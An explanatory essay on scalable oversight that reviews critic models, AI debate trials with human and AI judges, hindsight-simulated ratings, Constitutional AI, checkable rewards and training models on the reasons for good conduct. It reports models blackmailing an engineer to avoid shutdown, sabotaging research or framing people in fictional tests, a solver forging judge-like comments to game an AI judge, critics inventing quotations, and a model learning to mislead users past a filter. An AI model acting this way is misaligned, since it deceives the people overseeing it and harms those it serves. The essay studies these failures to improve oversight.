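CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote critiques of computer code. OpenAI trained it partly on programs into which contractors had inserted bugs, so OpenAI knew what a good critique should find. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites it as evidence that critiques help people find flaws, though critics sometimes invent problems. The paper also cites a finding that larger models become better critics but write answers that are harder to criticise, so critics may not keep up.

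The benefit depends on whether the critic catches the errors that people miss. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted about 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. Suppose a critic finds the bug in 60% of wrong programs, and people always reject a program once they have seen its bug. If the critic's misses are unrelated to people's, people would accept 19% of wrong programs (0.4 × 0.48). If the critic tends to miss the same bugs as people, that share could be as high as 40%.

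Elasky and colleagues measured the effect with AI judges, using programming contest problems and the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7–16 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The false positive rate fell by 7–10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many right answers as before. This helps training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the policy a mistake, which is worse than withholding a reward for a right one.

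The critic made no clear difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the work much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could test for both problems with little effort before relying on a critic. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

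### How a debate can expose a wrong answer

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions that judges can get wrong by relying on their general beliefs. One question was whether 1970s US policy on supersonic aircraft restricted an existing market or focused on exploratory research. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose research, which is wrong.

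In a debate on this question, the debater arguing for research might point out that Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, before a prototype had flown. This is true, and a judge who heard nothing else would probably take it as confirmation. The opponent could reply that Britain and France built Concorde, that it carried paying passengers to Washington from 1976, and that US rules prohibited it from flying faster than sound over land. The debater for research must then either deny that Concorde carried passengers, which the judge can easily check, or explain why those passengers didn't count as a market. The judge can get close to the right answer without knowing the history of aviation policy.

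A single adviser arguing for research could have mentioned the cancelled project and left out Concorde. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a study in which many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser has a reason to bring up that evidence.

The debate works here because the opponent can point to something the judge can check. If the dispute depended on a confidential report or a hundred pages of calculation, the judge would hear two confident arguments and have little basis for choosing between them. Debate also fails if both models make the same mistake, since neither will challenge it.

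### Debate trials with human judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debates about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read but the judges could not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser, and 60% with no help.

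The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a language model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Selecting for approval in this way made AI judges more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised them. But the judges couldn't see the story, and Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks in similar experiments where judges can see the text. Some of the benefit apparently comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge weigh it.

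Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions, COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about it were true. The judges could question the AI debaters or a single AI adviser over three rounds. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the adviser. For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 percentage points higher with debate than with the adviser. For sceptics it was about 5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

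The adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The table shows how often people ended up with the right answer in each situation.

| | Person was right at first | Person was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

A misleading adviser talked people out of a correct answer about half the time, but an adviser who was right corrected three-quarters of people's mistakes. The comparison with debate therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong. The figures in each row combine to give an accuracy of 84% after a correct adviser and 37% after a wrong one. At those rates, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would have matched debate.

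Many chatbots do better than that on everyday questions, so the experiment probably overstates debate's advantage there. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the adviser choose its own answer. On the hardest questions, though, a developer may not know whether the adviser is right 90% of the time or 40%, and debate offers some protection if it is only 40%.

Carro and colleagues ran their own trial with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and each participant judged one question. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who had a single adviser. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Its final lead of nine points could easily be chance, because each of the two groups had fewer than 100 judges. The improvement within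 the debate group is better evidence for debate.

Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the judges. A developer could train only on these confident verdicts, but would lose most of the data, and the model might learn mainly from easy questions and opinionated people.

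The same debates were much less reliable with AI judges. When the models were given no instruction about what to believe, the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false general belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after. This matters because training can require millions of verdicts, and people can supply only a small fraction of them.

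### Training with an opponent

In the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, a model learned to exploit a weaker AI judge on maths problems. Kenton and colleagues also tested a version with debate, in which they trained one model to play two roles, solving problems and criticising the solutions. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If it accepted the solution in six of them, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gained whatever the solver lost.

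| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check of the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the automatic check. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two extra points to a developer who has no answer key to show when to stop.

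When trained without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. When trained with a critic, the solver did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed.

Critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for winning, and they too learned tricks, such as quibbling about the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, they wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time. Limiting objections to 150 words or fewer fixed this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

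When the judge was deliberately weakened, critics even invented quotations from the solutions. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a critic alone. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they only measured how well judges labelled finished answers and did not train any debaters. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit with their normal judge. An extra round may therefore be worth adding only when the judge is weak and the debaters are learning to exploit it.

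All of this work used maths problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

*RLHS* proposes another way to inform raters, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which asks for the rating after the user has acted on the answer and seen what happened. Real consequences may take weeks to appear, so a language model simulates them. In the shopping task, the simulated customer buys the television, finds out whether it has the right screen, and then rates the chatbot. Training then uses PPO or DPO as usual.

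Suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether a television has an OLED screen. The chatbot doesn't know, and half of such televisions have one. In this made-up example, customers who rate the answer immediately give a confident yes 1 and an admission of uncertainty 0.4, so ordinary training favours the unsupported claim. If customers rate the answer after delivery instead, those whose television has an OLED screen still give a confident yes 1, but the others give it −1, for an average of 0. If the admission of uncertainty still gets 0.4, training on these later ratings favours it.

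In a study with real users, a chatbot trained on simulated hindsight was better at helping people reach their goals than one trained on immediate ratings, and people were more satisfied with it. This suggests the simulated consequences were realistic enough to be useful, at least for shopping.

A returned television is an unusually clear consequence. Someone who follows medical advice and recovers may not know whether the advice helped. A user who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise to a sister never finds out how an apology would have gone. Evaluators judging in hindsight can also rate good advice poorly because of bad luck, as when a sensible investment falls in value the following month. And if the simulator reproduces the user's false belief, the simulated consequences will seem to confirm it.

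### Better-informed people still disagree

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a critique then reveals a factual error in A. Half of A's supporters switch, so B now wins 65% of the comparisons. The remaining 35% know about the error but still prefer A, perhaps because it treats their religion with more respect. With even starting odds and η = 5, the best policy gives B about 96% of the time, so the majority still determines almost all of the model's answers even though the critique changed which answer wins.

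Critiques can at least help a developer tell which kind of disagreement evaluators have. If most people change their minds when they learn a fact, the original disagreement came largely from undue approval. If they still disagree after a good critique, the disagreement is more likely to reflect values, and the developer might then want one of the methods that preserve it. The developer would need to record ratings before and after the critique, and check that the critique didn't simply favour one side.

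Debate has the same limit. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate after debate, at 71% and 69%, but every claim they judged was either true or false. On a question that also involves values, a debate could correct factual errors on both sides and still leave the judges divided.

### AI feedback guided by written principles

Developers can also have an AI model judge the answers. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human choices in training a reward model. The original version used AI choices for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness.

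Using an AI to judge answers against written principles is much cheaper than hiring people, and anyone can read the principles, whereas the standards of 40 contractors are mostly unwritten. The AI can also compare every answer with a long document without getting tired or wanting to be agreed with. But it learned to judge partly from human text and human ratings, so it can have the same biases.

Elasky and colleagues cite work in which strong AI judges matched human preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves. The bias towards length could come from human raters, but AI judges add the bias towards their own answers. In Williams and colleagues' study, a filter that removed harmful conversations taught the model a less obvious way to mislead users, which shows how a policy can learn to work around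 an AI judge's standards.

Having evaluators choose between two answers, the usual form of feedback in RLHF, may even make them easier for a model to exploit. Kenton and colleagues found that their model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it assessed them one at a time. The judge's choices depended partly on qualities other than correctness, and the model learned to produce solutions with those qualities.

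A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels doesn't have to repeat all of its mistakes. Osooli and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse it can be:

√(error of the trained model) ≤ √(error of the labeller) + √(disagreement between them)

The errors are average squared differences from the scores people would give, and the disagreement is the average squared difference between the two models' scores. If the labeller's error is 0.04 and the disagreement is 0.01, the trained model's error is at most (0.2 + 0.1)², or 0.09. A trained model that copies the labeller exactly has the same error. If it disagrees with the labeller, it may be correcting mistakes or adding new ones, and the formula gives the same limit in either case. The limit also applies only to the kinds of answer the weaker model would give, whereas training tends to move a policy towards unfamiliar ones.

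Written principles don't remove disagreement either, since people who agree on a principle can still disagree about which answer satisfies it. If 60% of people would choose one answer and 40% the other, an AI judge that interprets the principle the same way each time will choose the same answer every time. The reward model is then trained on unanimous labels that omit the minority's preference. Asking the public to write the principles changes whose views the principles express, but the AI judge still has to apply them to each case.

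### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace a judge's opinion with a program that compares a maths answer with the known one, runs code against a set of tests, or checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The policy earns the reward only if its work passes, so flattery and a confident tone don't help.

This kind of reward produced the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, it raised people's false positive rate far less than the flawed rewards did. For questions with a reliable answer key, it is the best-supported remedy for undeserved approval.

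The reward is only as reliable as the check, however. Wen and colleagues' flawed programming reward was also automatic, but it used just two easy tests. A program that gives the wrong result for 5% of inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 90% of the time and 34 tests 17% of the time. It will almost never pass 200 tests, unless they all miss the same rare case. Training makes the problem worse by repeatedly rewarding whichever wrong programs pass.

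A formal proof covers every case, so it doesn't depend on choosing good test inputs. But it establishes only the statement someone wrote down. A proof that a program always returns a sorted list doesn't show that the list contains the user's data, because an empty list is sorted too.

Checking only the final answer also doesn't test the reasoning behind it. A model can earn full reward for a correct number at the end of a faulty argument, and a student who reads the argument may learn something false. Kenton and colleagues also observed a larger gap between reward on training problems and reward on new ones when they checked answers automatically than when they used an AI judge, though they don't know why. So even a correct reward can teach habits that don't fully carry over to new problems.

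None of these checks can determine how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia or comfort a grieving user. A developer who combines checked rewards with human approval still has to choose whose approval to seek for such answers. Even when a program can count the errors in code, a team must decide whether to prefer a short solution or one that beginners can read.

### Teaching the reasons behind good conduct

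Anthropic has also tried to change what a model learns from examples by explaining why a good action is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this work began after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that a gap in training largely caused this. Almost all of Claude 4's training in helpful and harmless behaviour, including RLHF, had used ordinary chats and had never covered an agent that could read and send email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from stories about AI. It misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude.

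The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in such tests.

| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with explanations | About 1% |
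| Advice to users facing their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect on their own, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding reasons had a much larger effect. The advice data always had the user facing the dilemma, yet it worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. Its success depended heavily on the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, much as in Constitutional AI.

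One of the failed attempts used the preference model from Anthropic's own RLHF to choose the best examples. Training on them worked even worse than training on examples chosen by an AI judge that checked only whether the AI had behaved well. The researchers believe the preference model was a poor guide to how an AI should act in these situations. A reward model that predicts people's approval well in chats can still be unreliable for decisions those chats never covered.

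Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail in one set of tests from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

Most importantly, such training has to carry over to situations unlike the tests. Direct training on dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to use the newer methods. A model can therefore do well on a familiar test and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on the advice data gave better results on a broader audit, which suggests that the model learned something more general.

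Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic view from another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found that some training failed to carry over, but it makes their best results harder to treat as typical. Those results came from older models and a few kinds of fictional scenario, and newer models do a much wider range of work.

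Explaining reasons also leaves open whose reasons the model should learn. The constitution can explain why blackmail is wrong, which few people would dispute. But thoughtful people disagree about how to weigh a user's freedom against possible harm, and the constitution's explanation teaches the model one company's answer. A model that has learned that reasoning may apply it more consistently than one that only imitates examples, but this consistency is an advantage only for people who accept the answer.

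The method doesn't fix a bad reward, either. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe this method would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking when training encourages it. If a model learns why honesty matters and then earns more reward for hiding its mistakes, the later training works against the earlier lesson. They list rewards that are consistent with the constitution among the things training still needs.
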